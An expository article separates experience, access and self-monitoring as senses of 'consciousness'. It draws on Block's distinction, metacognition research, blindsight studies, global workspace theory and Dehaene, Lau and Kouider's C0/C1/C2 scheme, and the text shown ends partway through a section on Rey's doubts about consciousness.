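# Metacognition and consciousness: separating experience, access and self-monitoring

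## What do people mean by "consciousness"?

"Consciousness" ordinarily means awareness of oneself and the world. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists use the word in several senses, and much of their disagreement comes from shifting from one sense to another. Most of the scientific argument involves three: having experiences, having information available for thought and action, and keeping track of one's own mind.

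Suppose a driver glances down and notices that the fuel light has come on. The light looks a certain way to her, a small amber glow at the edge of the dial. She can also use what she has seen when she tells her passenger, works out the distance to the next petrol station or changes lanes. And she can judge whether she saw correctly. If the sun was on the dashboard, she may doubt that the light was on and look again.

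The way the light looks to her is part of her **phenomenal consciousness**, or experience for short. A mental state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you see red or feel pain.

Her ability to mention the light and plan around it is **access consciousness**, or access. A content is access-conscious when the mind broadcasts it for use in reasoning, report and the rational control of action. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished experience from access in a 1995 paper, and whether one ever occurs without the other is still in dispute.

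Her doubt about the glance is a case of **metacognition**, or self-monitoring, in which a system represents, evaluates or regulates its own mental processes. The doubt is about her seeing, and only indirectly about the fuel tank. Access does not require metacognition. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012) point out in *Metacognition* that people have access to a stimulus whenever they respond to it or classify it, even if they make no judgement about themselves. The reverse also happens, since people sometimes adjust their behaviour after an error without reporting that they made one.

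The word has other uses that are best set aside. Doctors use "conscious" to mean awake, so a patient under general anaesthetic is not conscious. Some psychologists use "self-conscious" to mean having a concept of oneself, which they test by marking an animal's or a toddler's face and watching whether it touches the mark when it looks in a mirror. The driver is awake and would recognise herself in the rear-view mirror whether or not she notices the fuel light, so neither meaning helps with her case.

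One proposal, discussed in an online exchange about the word "consciousness", is to say "metacognition" whenever self-monitoring is meant. A stronger version would use "metacognition" in most cases where people now say "consciousness".

### Where "metacognition" comes from

Research on metacognition predates the term. In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, on the experience of failing to recall something that one is sure one knows. Participants first tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they missed, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it, and then they took a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were better than chance, and Hart concluded that the feeling of knowing is a relatively accurate indicator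 of what is stored in memory.

Feelings of knowing predicted memory only weakly in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984). In this study, 32 students ranked the questions they had missed by how strongly they felt they knew the answers. On a four-option test, they then picked the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 25% expected from blind guessing. The average correlation between the strength of the feeling and success on the test was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was low partly because students can choose correctly by luck or by ruling out the other options. The experimenters therefore also used a test with no wrong options, flashing the correct answer on a screen for about 27 milliseconds, then for slightly longer each time, until the student could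 read it. Students with a stronger feeling of knowing an answer tended to need fewer flashes to read it, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.16.

Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that checks whether an item is in memory, which saves them from searching for something that is not there. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer's directory, which lists files without opening them, but argues that people cannot consult any such list. A person asked for a name starts searching, and fragments come to mind, such as a first letter, a related fact or a similar word. The more fragments come to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling of knowing.

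On Koriat's account, wrong fragments of memory strengthen the feeling of knowing, as right ones do. His example is the question of which tiny principality lies between France and Spain. Someone who wrongly answers "Liechtenstein" may feel as sure as someone who correctly answers "Andorra". If Koriat is right, self-monitoring is an estimate that people make from clues, and they can get it wrong much as they can misjudge a distance.

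The vocabulary came from research on children. The psychologist John Flavell introduced "metamemory" in 1971, according to Koriat's handbook chapter *Metacognition and Consciousness*. "Metacognition" followed later in the decade, modelled on "metalanguage", a language for talking about a language. Flavell used it to mean people's knowledge of cognitive phenomena in general, including attention, memory and problem-solving. In a 1975 paper summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he and Henry Wellman also argued that metacognition is naturally a form of social cognition, in which we apply to ourselves what we understand about people. On that view, young children should have little metacognition because they do not yet attribute mental states to anyone. Hart had asked a different question, which does not require a theory of people. He asked how well people who cannot recall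 an answer predict whether they will recognise it.

Most researchers now use the framework from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990). It splits cognition into an *object level*, which remembers, reads or perceives, and a *meta level*, which contains a working model of the object level. Information passes in both directions, which Nelson and Narens compare to a telephone handset. In *monitoring*, which is like listening, the meta level receives information about how the object level is doing. In *control*, which is like speaking, the meta level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object level does. The object level has no model of the meta level.

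Their running illustration is a student preparing for an exam, and it goes roughly like this:

1. She decides how well she needs to know each item, allowing for what she will forget before the day.
2. She looks the material over, judges which items will be hard to learn, and plans to give those more time.
3. She studies an item and then judges whether she could produce it in the exam. If she cannot recall it even now, she judges whether it is in memory at all, which is Hart's feeling of knowing.
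4. She compares that judgement with the level she set in step 1. If it falls short she chooses a strategy, studies some more and judges again. If not, she moves on to the next item.

The judgements are monitoring, and the decisions about time and strategy are control. A student who monitors badly therefore studies badly, even when she follows her own judgements exactly. In an earlier experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, the experimenters told students to study each item until they were sure of getting everything right on the test. The students recalled 49% of the items.

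Because of results like this, Nelson and Narens wanted psychologists to treat people's reports about their own minds as data to explain, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope to learn where it is accurate and where it distorts. Early astronomers, by contrast, assumed that the telescope gave a true view of the sky. Nearly all the later work on confidence and awareness depends on such reports, so the advice is still relevant.

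### Feeling unsure and thinking that one is unsure

The driver's doubt about the fuel light could take two different forms. She might feel a slight unease that makes her look back at the dial before she has formed any thought about it. Or she might think, in words, "I'm not certain I saw that."

The unease is an example of **procedural metacognition**, which means using cues such as ease or uncertainty to regulate one's own processing, without relying on concepts of mental states. The thought is an example of **reflection**, which means explicitly noticing that one is having a particular experience or thought. Explicit metacognition is slightly broader than reflection because it also includes general beliefs about one's abilities. For example, a student may expect to fail a mathematics test because she has absorbed a stereotype about women and mathematics. She is judging her own cognition,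 but she may not be attending to any particular thought or feeling.

The cues behind procedural metacognition, such as how easily an answer comes, are useful but unreliable. Answers that come easily are often correct, but when people reason in a hurry, they overlook parts of the problem, and the ease of answering gives them a false sense of being right.

Researchers disagree about whether procedural metacognition is really metacognition. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and others hold that uncertainty counts as metacognitive only when the thinker explicitly represents it, by judging "I am uncertain". Their opponents hold that a feeling of uncertainty is enough. For example, if three-year-olds can decline memory questions and do better on the ones they accept than on the ones they decline, the permissive view is that they are monitoring their own memory, while the strict view is that they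 may only have learned which situations tend to be rewarded.

Supporters of a strict definition of metacognition reasonably object that if all unconscious self-regulation counts, so does keeping one's balance, which nobody wants to call metacognition. The usual reply is that metacognition assesses activities aimed at information, such as remembering or categorising, and works through conscious feelings.

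That reply brings experience back in and makes "procedural" ambiguous. Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, places such feelings halfway between automatic and deliberate processing. The inference that produces the feeling is unconscious and unintentional, but the feeling itself is conscious, so procedural metacognition need not be unconscious. Yet in the handbook chapter Koriat also grants that monitoring and control can happen without consciousness, even though most researchers in the field tacitly assume otherwise. When somebody reports that an animal "has metacognition", then, they might mean that it has thoughts about its own mind, that it feels doubt, or only that it adjusts its behaviour to its own unreliability. What the report implies about consciousness depends on which they mean.

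### Blindsight

**Blindsight** comes up in almost every argument about these distinctions. Most signals from the eyes to the cortex arrive first at the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. People who lose part of it report that they are blind in the corresponding part of the visual field, but some can still answer questions about what is there if an experimenter insists that they guess. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) defines the condition as visual discrimination without acknowledged awareness.

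An early patient, D.B., was asked to choose between two options, such as two colours or two locations, for a target he said he could not see. He was right far more often than chance would predict. According to Scientific American, this astonished him because he thought he was guessing at random. Weiskrantz and his co-workers had borrowed the method from animal research, in which monkeys without a primary visual cortex could still learn visual tasks.

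Weiskrantz's own experiments with another patient, G.Y., show the pattern in more detail. G.Y. had damaged his left primary visual cortex in a road accident at the age of eight. In each trial, a spot moved in one of two directions in his blind field, and he had four keys for responding. Two were for the direction, and he had to press one of them even if he was guessing. The other two were for reporting whether he had had any experience of the event, however slight. When Weiskrantz's team reduced the contrast between the spot and its background, G.Y. reported an experience on far fewer trials. His answers about direction stayed accurate, including on the trials where he reported nothing.

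Weiskrantz also answers the suspicion that light was leaking into the healthy part of the visual field. Everyone has a natural blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients do not detect a light that falls entirely within that spot, which shows that the light does not spill over, but they reliably detect the same light in the blind field around it.

Weiskrantz estimated that only a minority of people with the relevant damage show blindsight, and because the testing is long and tiring, researchers have mostly studied a few people intensively. In *The nature of blindsight*, Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022) separate type I, in which patients report no awareness at all, from type II, in which they report some feeling that something is there and may deny that the feeling is visual. G.Y. sometimes "knew" that a fast-moving object had passed but said he had not seen it.

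Derrien and colleagues describe two readings of blindsight. The first is that it is very poor but conscious vision, and the patients are strict about what they will call seeing. This is supported by one patient who was accurate only on trials where she reported some faint awareness on a graded scale. The second is that the processing is unconscious. The evidence for this includes a task in which G.Y. could report a stimulus's direction by guessing, but fell to chance when he had to give the opposite direction, for instance answering "right" when an arrow pointed left.

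The reversal result also bears on access, because information that could guide a guess was apparently not available for following a simple instruction. A patient who insists on "just guessing" while getting most answers right is also misjudging their own performance. So in the clearest cases, experience (if the patient's report is accurate), access and accurate self-monitoring all seem to be missing, while the patient can still tell one stimulus from another. This is why theorists with quite different accounts of consciousness can all cite the same few patients as evidence, and why experimenters went on to ask whether such a patient would bet on his guesses.

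## How do experience, access and self-monitoring differ?

Ned Block made the best-known argument for separating the senses of "consciousness". In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), he calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" because the word covers several different things.

Block compares this with a seventeenth-century confusion about heat. Experimenters in Florence used a single term, roughly "degree of heat", for both temperature and heat. Sometimes they measured it by whether a hot object would melt paraffin, which depends on the object's temperature, and sometimes by how much ice the object melted in a fixed time, which depends on how much heat it gives off. The two tests could rank the same pair of objects in opposite orders. A red-hot needle melts paraffin and a large pan of lukewarm water does not, but the pan melts far more ice. Both measurements were sound,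 and the paradox arose because the experimenters used one term for two quantities.

Block thinks "consciousness" is harder to sort out because it is hard to imagine having an experience that we could not use or reflect on. Once the driver thinks about how the fuel light looks, she is also using the information and monitoring her own mind. To show that the three differ, Block has to find, or at least describe, cases in which one occurs without another.

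### What counts as access

Block thinks nobody can define experience without circularity, so he points to it with near-synonyms and examples such as tasting, smelling and being in pain. In his 1995 definition of access, a state is access-conscious if having it makes its content "poised" for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Speech is the least important of these uses, because Block wants to allow that chimpanzees have access to what they perceive. The word "rational" excludes the prompted guesses of blindsight patients.

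Block replaced "poised" with "broadcast" when he revised the article as *Concepts of Consciousness*. He credits the objection behind the change to *Consciousness without conflation* (Atkinson and Davies, 1995), which pointed out that "poised" describes a disposition, something that would happen in the right circumstances. A content can be poised for use while nobody is using it, just as a glass is fragile while it sits safely on a shelf. An experience, by contrast, is something that is happening.

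Atkinson and Davies wanted Block to explain the disposition, not drop it. A glass is fragile because of its structure, and the ordinary explanation of why a person can report a pain is that it hurts. On this view, experience explains access. But Block wanted the information-processing notion of access that best matches experience, so that one could fairly ask whether the two are the same thing. A disposition cannot be identical with an event, so defining access as a disposition would have settled the question by definition. Broadcasting avoids this problem because it happens at a particular time, as experience does.

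Atkinson and Davies held that experience is the basis of access, so they also predicted that brain damage cutting the right connections could leave experience without access, but that access without experience should not occur. Block agreed that the known cases tend to fit this prediction. He was less sure of the explanation, because whether a person can use a thought also depends on the rest of the system, and the same thought may be accessible at one time and not at another.

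### Global workspace theory

Block took the word "broadcast" from **global workspace theory**, the main account of how access works. The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced it in 1988, with an early design for artificial intelligence in mind, in which separate programs shared their results on a common "blackboard". According to the theory, a content becomes conscious roughly like this:

1. Many specialised systems in the brain work at the same time, on faces, words, movements and so on. Most of what they do stays unconscious.
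2. Their results compete for the workspace, which has room for very little at once.
3. The workspace broadcasts the winning content to the other systems, which can then use it for remembering, speaking or planning.
4. What those systems do with it can enter the workspace in turn, so a person can work through a problem in steps, such as multiplying 12 by 13 in their head.

So when the driver sees the fuel light, the information reaches the systems that handle speech, arithmetic and steering, and she can mention the light while working out the distance to the petrol station.

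Baars supports the theory with pairs of similar processes, one conscious and one not. If you stare at a single letter on a page, you are aware of its neighbours but not of the print further out, even though your brain uses that print to aim the next movement of your eyes. You can report, remember and act on the letter, but you can't do any of these with the print further out.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed a neural version of the theory. A weak signal from the senses fades out, but a stronger one sets off a sudden spread of self-sustaining activity, which he calls ignition. BrainFacts' book review of *Consciousness and the Brain* describes ignition as all-or-none and puts it about 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. Dehaene's simulations suggest that people miss a word that flashes by too quickly because the input is gone before higher brain areas can amplify the signal.

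Block thinks global workspace theory is a good kind of theory for access, but he objects when its supporters present it as a theory of experience. Baars, for example, says his theory covers experiences such as the feeling of a toothache. The workspace explains how information about the tooth reaches the systems that control speech and planning. To explain why the tooth hurts, Baars must also claim that being in the workspace and being felt are the same thing.

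### Pulling experience and access apart

Patients with ordinary blindsight guess only when an experimenter prompts them and offers a few options. Block asks us to imagine a patient who has learnt to prompt himself. Without being asked, he says that there is a horizontal line in his blind field but that he does not see it. He just knows it is there, as some people know the time without looking at a clock. He can reason from this knowledge and act on it, but he insists that having it is nothing like seeing a line in the healthy part of his visual field.

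Block calls this **superblindsight**. The example of access without experience is the state of the patient's visual system that produces his thought about the line, not the thought itself, which may be conscious in every sense.

The superblindsight patient is imaginary, and Block knew of no real one. The nearest candidate was Helen, a monkey who had lost nearly all of her visual cortex and could still, in some situations, get about as if she saw. But some of that cortex remained, and nobody had controlled where images fell on her eyes, so she may have been seeing in the ordinary way. Block also suggests that when you pick up two objects in turn, you may feel the weight of each and know which is heavier without feeling the difference, though he admits this is hard to judge by introspection. Superblindsight therefore shows that access without experience is a coherent idea, but there is little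 evidence that it ever happens.

In Block's best-known and more ordinary example of experience without access, you are deep in conversation when, at noon, you suddenly realise that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside, and has been for some time. Block says that you were experiencing the noise all along, but that only at noon did it become available for you to reason about and mention. If you also realised that you *had been hearing* a noise, that would be self-monitoring, because it is a thought about your own mind. In Block's version you think only about the street.

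Most people recognise this situation, but it is weak evidence because it relies on looking back. Perhaps you had no experience of the drill until noon, and then reconstructed the earlier noise from a trace in memory. Block avoided another familiar example, the refrigerator hum that people notice only when it stops, for a related reason. People may get so used to the hum that they stop experiencing it, and then experience only the change.

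In a commentary printed with Block's article, the philosopher Jennifer Church raised a different problem. She suggested that you may have had access to the noise before noon, because it made you talk louder or move closer to your friend. Block replied that raising your voice is not the free use in reasoning that his definition requires. If it did count as access, the guesses of blindsight patients would count too, and blindsight would become a real case of access without experience. The reply is good because any change that loosens the definition to remove one gap between experience and access opens another. But the reply assumes that the patients have no experience of what they guess about.

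### Self-monitoring on its own

Block calls the remaining sense "monitoring-consciousness" and finds three ideas under it. The first is inner perception, in which a person experiences their own states much as they experience a sound. The second is internal scanning, in which a system collects information about its own workings. The third, which Block calls metacognitive, is having the thought that one is in a certain state.

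Block accepts experience, access and self-monitoring as kinds of consciousness. He objects only to identifying experience with one of the others, as higher-order theories do with self-monitoring. Self-monitoring understood as inner perception already includes experience, so his counterexamples concern internal scanning and thoughts about one's own mental states.

Block thinks it very plausible that a dog with a sore paw feels pain, and quite possible that it has no thought about being in pain. If so, experience does not require that kind of self-monitoring. The dog does seem to have access to the pain, because it licks the paw that hurts and not another one.

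Block grants that it is attractive to think experience requires awareness of that experience. Suppose two dogs are in similar perceptual states, and the second also represents itself as being in its state. It is natural to say that the second dog is conscious, since it is aware of its own state. But this gives no reason to deny that the first dog is conscious. Denying that would require the further claim that every experience comes with an awareness of it, which the example of the dog in pain calls into question. The example uses a real animal, but nobody can observe the pain directly or confirm that the dog has no thought about it.

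Scanning without experience is easier to find. The philosopher Georges Rey noted in 1983 that ordinary laptops can scan themselves in various ways, and that nobody thinks of a laptop as conscious. Because Rey believed that internal scanning was essential to consciousness, he concluded that the concept of consciousness is incoherent. Block concludes only that scanning and experience are different. Anyone can check that a laptop scans itself, but its lack of experience is an assumption, though one that nearly everybody shared about the computers of the time.

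A defender of higher-order theory can reply that a laptop has no thoughts about itself. Block therefore also imagines a case with real thoughts. Using biofeedback and brain imaging from the distant future, a man learns to detect in himself a repressed Freudian thought that it would be nice to kill his father and marry his mother. He just comes to know that he has this thought, as we know that we are hungry, without inferring it from his behaviour. Yet there is nothing it is like for him to have the repressed thought.

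The details matter because David Rosenthal's higher-order theory says that a state is conscious when we have a thought about it that does not come from inference or observation. Rosenthal needs this condition because a man who infers from his behaviour that he is angry does not become consciously angry by doing so. The biofeedback user meets the condition, but Block says the repressed thought is still not an experience. A defender of the theory could answer that it would become one. Nobody has been in this situation, so we can only compare intuitions about it.

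The table sets out the combinations, reading each case as Block describes it.

| Case | Experience | Access | Self-monitoring | Imagined or observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | No | No, only prompted guesses | No | Observed; the lack of experience rests on patients' reports |
| Superblindsight | No | Yes | Yes, he knows that he knows without seeing | Imagined |
| The drill before noon | Yes | No | No | Familiar from everyday life; rests on introspection |
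| A dog in pain | Yes | Yes | No thought about the pain | Real animals; the pain and the missing thought are assumptions |
| A self-scanning laptop | No | Not at issue | Scanning only | Real machines; the lack of experience is an assumption |
| The biofeedback user's repressed thought | No | Partly: he can reason about having the thought, but perhaps not from it | Yes | Imagined |

Each of these cases is hypothetical or relies on assumptions about experience. The cases are good evidence that we have several concepts, since we can understand each description without contradiction, but much weaker evidence that experience and access ever separate in a human brain.

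### The mistake about blindsight

Block's main purpose in 1995 was to criticise a particular argument about what consciousness is for. The argument starts from the observation that a thirsty blindsight patient will not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. (Block notes that the example takes some licence, because such patients probably could not make out a glass.) It runs as follows:

1. The patient is not conscious of the glass.
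2. His brain has information about the glass, but he does not use it to reason, speak or act.
3. So the function of consciousness is to let people use such information.

In step 1, "consciousness" could mean access or experience. If it means access, the conclusion is true but trivial, since access just is the availability of information for these uses. If it means experience, the conclusion is interesting but does not follow, because the patient lacks both and the lack of access is enough to explain why he does not reach. The fallacy is to credit experience with the obvious function of access.

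Block found the same confusion in the philosopher John Searle's discussion of epilepsy. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had described patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, but did so mechanically and couldn't cope with anything new. Searle took them to be totally unconscious, and inferred that consciousness makes behaviour flexible and creative. But a man who walks through a crowd presumably sees the people he avoids, and Penfield described failures of planning and decision and mentioned no loss of sensation. Elsewhere Searle wrote that a driver who was totally unconscious of the road would crash, although he had allowed that a totally unconscious epileptic could drive home. Block thinks Searle means access when he talks about the crash and experience when he talks about the epileptic.

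Block is not claiming that experience has no function. The missing experience may be what causes the missing access, and he calls this a bold hypothesis that deserves a test. He compares three arrangements, starting from a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter:

- **Experience as a gateway.** Schacter's model places experience between the specialised senses and the executive system, which controls reasoning and action. Information has to pass through experience before a person can use it.
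- **Experience and executive control as one system.** Here losing one means losing the other.
- **Experience as an after-effect.** Information reaches the executive system first, and experience plays no part in controlling action.

Damage early in the pathway would remove both experience and access under all three arrangements, so we cannot use the patient's failure to reach for the glass to decide which is right. Block offers one piece of evidence against the single system. Sometimes the answer to a hard problem pops into a person's mind, so the reasoning that produced it must have gone on without being experienced.

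### Is experience just better access?

Functionalists, who hold that mental states are defined by what they do, have an obvious answer to superblindsight. The imaginary patient can tell that there is a line, but not its colour or exact shape, so his access is poor compared with normal sight. If experience is access of very high quality, then he lacks experience because his access is not good enough, and the case does not separate experience from access.

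Block responds by grading access by quality. Real blindsight patients have poor access, the superblindsight patient has medium access, and normal sight usually provides high-quality access. He then argues that experience sometimes occurs with only medium access. If you wave a coloured object near your ear, there is a position at which you can hardly make out its shape or colour but still see it move, and you experience that movement. The superblindsight patient supposedly has about as much information and experiences nothing, so the quality of access cannot be the whole difference between the two cases. However, the argument depends on this patient, and a functionalist can refuse to believe in him.

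In his commentary on Block's article, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says he thinks conscious states differ only in how rich their content is and how much influence they have. He asks us to suppose that the imaginary patient's blind field is as informative as normal sight. At a glance, the patient could tell us that there is a bright orange X, about two inches high, in Times Roman type on a blue-green background, with a grey smudge on one arm. Dennett says we should not believe such a person if he told us he had no visual experience.

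Block agrees that this is hard to accept, but denies that richness explains it. With your eyes closed you can distinguish a few shades of light and dark, which is experience with hardly any content. Real blindsight patients can shape a hand to grasp an object they say they cannot see, which takes more information than telling light from dark. These examples work well against the idea that experience is simply rich content, but less well against Dennett's actual view, which also counts influence. You can easily report and reason about the light and dark behind your eyelids, while blindsight patients cannot do this with the information that guides their hands. Block says he can find counterexamples whether Dennett requires both richness and access or just one of them, but he does not consider a view on which more of one makes up for less of the other.

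Dennett's other objection is harder to answer. Block believes that blindsight patients lack experience because they say they do, but a report is the standard evidence of access. If experience can occur without access, a patient's denial shows only that he has no access, and he might be experiencing the stimulus anyway. Block concedes that he is assuming the patients lack experience, but he says the argument about the thirsty patient fails even if they have it, because then only access is missing. This defends his criticism of the argument, but the main evidence about experience still comes through access. Cohen and Dennett later defined access consciousness in terms of what people can report, which ties access to report more closely than Block's definition does.

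### Two concepts or two things?

Baars thinks that Block is trying to settle by reflection an empirical question, whether consciousness is one thing or several. People used to say that cancer was only a collection of different diseases, until research on the genes that control cell growth suggested a common underlying fault. Consciousness might likewise turn out to be one thing that takes many forms. In Baars's pairs of conscious and unconscious processes, experience and access appear and disappear together, and he doubts that evolution would produce two nearly identical capacities when one would do.

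Block answers that things can go together without being the same. Weight and mass are correlated at the surface of the Earth, but someone who studies only weight is not studying mass. He thinks researchers should look hardest at cases where experience and access seem to separate, and he criticizes Baars for passing over them. On evolution, he replies that an uninformed person might wonder why reproduction needs both sperm and eggs, but should not conclude that sperm are eggs.

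Block and Baars are both partly right. In *Empirical status of Block's phenomenal/access distinction*, Mangan (1997) objects that Block confuses a logical distinction with a claim about what exists, and that establishing the first gives almost no support to the second. Church makes a similar point with water and H₂O, which are different concepts of the same substance. Superblindsight and the biofeedback user are imaginary cases, so they are evidence about concepts and can't show that there are two things in the brain. To show that, Block needs real cases such as the drill, or the experiments with briefly flashed letters that he also cites. Baars needs more than a correlation to show that there is only one.

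Dehaene objects to separating experience from access, though he does distinguish access from metacognition. In his 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*, as quoted in the London Review of Books' review, he calls the idea of an experience distinct from access "highly misleading" and says that it "leads down a slippery slope to dualism", the view that the mind is something beyond the physical world. He prefers to start with access, which experimenters can study by comparing what people report with what happens in their brains.

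Block replies that an experience distinct from access could still be entirely physical. He describes the dispute as one between a computational view of the mind, on which only the processing matters and the same mind could run on different materials, and a biological view, on which the material matters too. He illustrates this with a computer that runs on water. An electrical machine might carry out the same computations without water, but the water in the hydraulic machine is still doing something. Experience might likewise be a physical feature of our brains that helps information get where it is needed, and it could sometimes be present when the information does not arrive.

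This answers the charge of dualism, since nothing in the comparison goes beyond physics. But Dehaene also has a more practical worry, that scientists may have no way to detect an experience a person cannot report. Block himself thinks that anyone uncomfortable with experience as a separate category should look closely at access, because it is a good candidate for what experience might turn out to be.

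## Should "metacognition" replace "consciousness"?

To clear up the confusion, Block proposed keeping the word "consciousness" and saying which sense one meant. In 1962, the psychologist George Miller had called it "a word worn smooth by a million tongues" and proposed banning it for a decade or two while psychologists found more exact terms for its several uses. Psychologists did not adopt the ban. *Towards a Science of Mind* (2018) cites Miller and lists "consciousness" among words to avoid, but uses it anyway because the works it discusses do, and notes that the issue is subjective experience.

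"Metacognition" is an obvious candidate for one of those more exact terms, but proposals to use it more widely differ a great deal. Some people ask only that speakers say "metacognition" when they mean self-monitoring. Some psychologists and neuroscientists treat self-monitoring as a large part of what consciousness science should study. A few philosophers would drop the concept of consciousness, or of experience, altogether. Each proposal needs its own defence, because a good argument for careful speech does not show that experience is unreal.

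### Careful speech

The modest proposal comes from an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The exchange began when snav, frustrated by unclear debates, especially about AI, posted a quiz in *snav's shortform*. The quiz, in the style of twenty questions, was meant to help people work out where they stand on whether some X is conscious.

One commenter said that when lay people bring up consciousness, they are really talking about something like metacognition, "whether the reasoner can correctly identify itself and its reasoning process". They get confused when someone who knows the philosophy then mentions *qualia*, the felt qualities of experiences such as the redness of red. The commenter wanted the quiz to open with a definition of consciousness. snav replied that people find a definition by taking the quiz, and leaned towards thinking that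 consciousness is an incoherent concept.

Another comment argued that the word "consciousness" is the problem because it refers to a combination of metacognition and the capacity for experience, although nobody ever had grounds for thinking that the two must go together. Combining them has led people to assume, for no good reason, that a system that cannot tell us about its experiences does not have any.

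One respondent defended keeping both words, arguing that AI clearly excels at metacognition while its consciousness is an open question, and that human babies are very likely conscious but lack metacognition. Researchers dispute both claims about metacognition. The counterargument was that "consciousness" can't be saved as a name for experience, because most people will always take it to include self-monitoring, and that "subjectivity" or "experiencingness" would be better. The respondent then accepted those terms for clarity.

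Nobody in the exchange wanted "metacognition" to replace "consciousness" entirely. They agreed that there are two things to talk about but disagreed about what to call the second one. The claim about lay speakers rests only on its writer's impression. There is some evidence that lay people do not share the philosophers' concept of experience. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery reported in 2010 that ordinary people were willing to say that a simple robot saw red but not that it felt pain, while philosophers, who treat both as experiences, tended to deny both. But this does not show that lay people mean metacognition by "consciousness", because neither seeing red nor feeling pain is a judgement about one's own mind.

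### A different subject for research

According to *Tudatosság és metakogníció viszonya* (Csíkos, 2006), a Hungarian survey of how consciousness and metacognition are related, serious comparison of the two began with Nelson's 1996 article *Consciousness and Metacognition*. Nelson wanted psychologists and philosophers to work on consciousness together, and thought that experiments on metacognition were a useful way to start. He first had to address an old argument that the mind cannot observe itself.

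Nelson uses the name "Comte's paradox" for the argument of the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte that a thinker cannot split into two people, one who thinks and one who watches the thinking, because nothing can be both observer and observed at the same time. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, compared the attempt to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own pigtail. If Comte was right, people's judgements about their own minds are worthless as evidence.

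Nelson's answer borrows from logic, and goes roughly as follows:

1. The sentence "What I am now saying is false" is false if it is true, and true if it is false.
2. The logician Alfred Tarski blocked this by separating levels. Sentences at the object level are about the world. Sentences at the meta level are about object-level sentences, and only there can anyone call those sentences true or false.
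3. Thinking can have levels too. If a process at the meta level monitors a different process at the object level, nothing has to observe itself, and the paradox goes away.

Csíkos points out that Tarski's remedy was aimed at sentences that refer to themselves, but paradoxes like the liar's also arise when two sentences refer to each other in a circle, and logicians have other ways of dealing with them. This probably isn't much of a problem for Nelson, because in the framework he built with Narens, the object level has no model of the meta level, so there is no circle.

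Flavell and his followers had included awareness in the meaning of "metacognition", but a two-level model requires only that one process carry information about another, and neither has to be conscious. Csíkos concludes that metacognition and consciousness are independent concepts. Metacognition can be conscious or unconscious, and people can be conscious of things that are not metacognitive, such as a tree.

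Researchers in Nelson's tradition have been careful about how much of consciousness they hope to explain. Koriat writes in the handbook chapter that metacognition appeals partly because it feels as if it might bring psychologists closer to dealing with the philosophers' questions, but that it will certainly not resolve them. He does claim that it addresses a defining property of consciousness, because being conscious of something implies knowing that one knows it. In Block's terms, that is a property of self-monitoring, which the dog with the sore paw in his example may lack.

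In BrainFacts' *Ask a Neuroscientist*, a researcher also gives practical reasons for focusing on metacognition. She complains that untested theories have made consciousness science look like a pseudoscience, and that funders prefer work with more immediate clinical uses. She uses metacognition to make theories of consciousness precise enough to test.

Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider proposed a more ambitious division in a 2017 review in *Science*, *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* They sort the brain's computations into three kinds:

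- **C0** is unconscious processing. Much of the work of recognising faces, understanding speech and evaluating chess positions belongs here.
- **C1** is global availability. The brain selects one piece of information and makes it available for many uses, including report. This is close to what Block calls access.
- **C2** is self-monitoring. The system obtains information about its own processing, for example about how likely it is to be wrong.

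They describe C1 and C2 as orthogonal, meaning either can occur without the other. The two may still use some of the same parts of the brain, and both depend on the prefrontal cortex.

Their example of C2 without C1 is typing, because typists slow down after a mistake even when they have not noticed making it. In a 2010 study by Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, skilled typists typed words while a program secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted others they had not made. The typists tended to take the blame for the inserted errors and the credit for the corrected ones, but their typing slowed down only after errors they had actually made.

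The review gives false memories as its example of C1 without C2. A person can recall a memory, report it and reason from it without an accurate sense of how reliable it is.

Neither example fully supports the claim that access and self-monitoring are orthogonal. The typists' slowing counts as self-monitoring only on a permissive definition. Someone who thinks, like Carruthers, that metacognition requires an explicit judgement will call it a well-trained reflex. A person who is confident in a false memory is still evaluating the memory, only badly, so that example shows that self-monitoring can fail while access works, not that access can occur without self-monitoring.

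Still, the division is a good reason not to replace "consciousness" with "metacognition" everywhere. Dehaene and his co-authors use "consciousness" for C1 (access) and C2 (self-monitoring) together, and they think the combination does more than either alone. Doubt that enters the workspace can last, affect later plans and be reported to other people. A child who knows which sums she can do from memory can choose a better method for a new one. If researchers called all of this "metacognition", they would need another word for access.

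Dehaene, Lau and Kouider's scheme covers the global availability of information (C1) and self-monitoring (C2), but has no category for experience. They anticipate this complaint and set the question aside as beyond the scope of their paper, noting only that in humans experience seems to disappear when C1 and C2 do, as in blindsight. Block had already argued, in response to this kind of evidence, that two things can occur together without being the same. In 2018 he joined Olivia Carter and several other researchers in a letter to *Science* objecting that the definition omits subjective experience. Lau has elsewhere urged colleagues not to equate metacognition with experience, so at least one author of the scheme does not think C2 covers it.

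### Dropping the concept

Rey, whose example of a self-scanning laptop Block borrowed, published *A Reason for Doubting the Existence of Consciousness* in 1983. He lists the abilities that people offer as the mark of consciousness, such as reasoning, using language and keeping track of one's own states. He argues that a programmer could give an ordinary computer a version of each, and that we still wouldn't call it conscious. He infers that we must think consciousness is something further, a sort of inner light, and concludes that we have no good reason to believe in this light, in computers or in ourselves.

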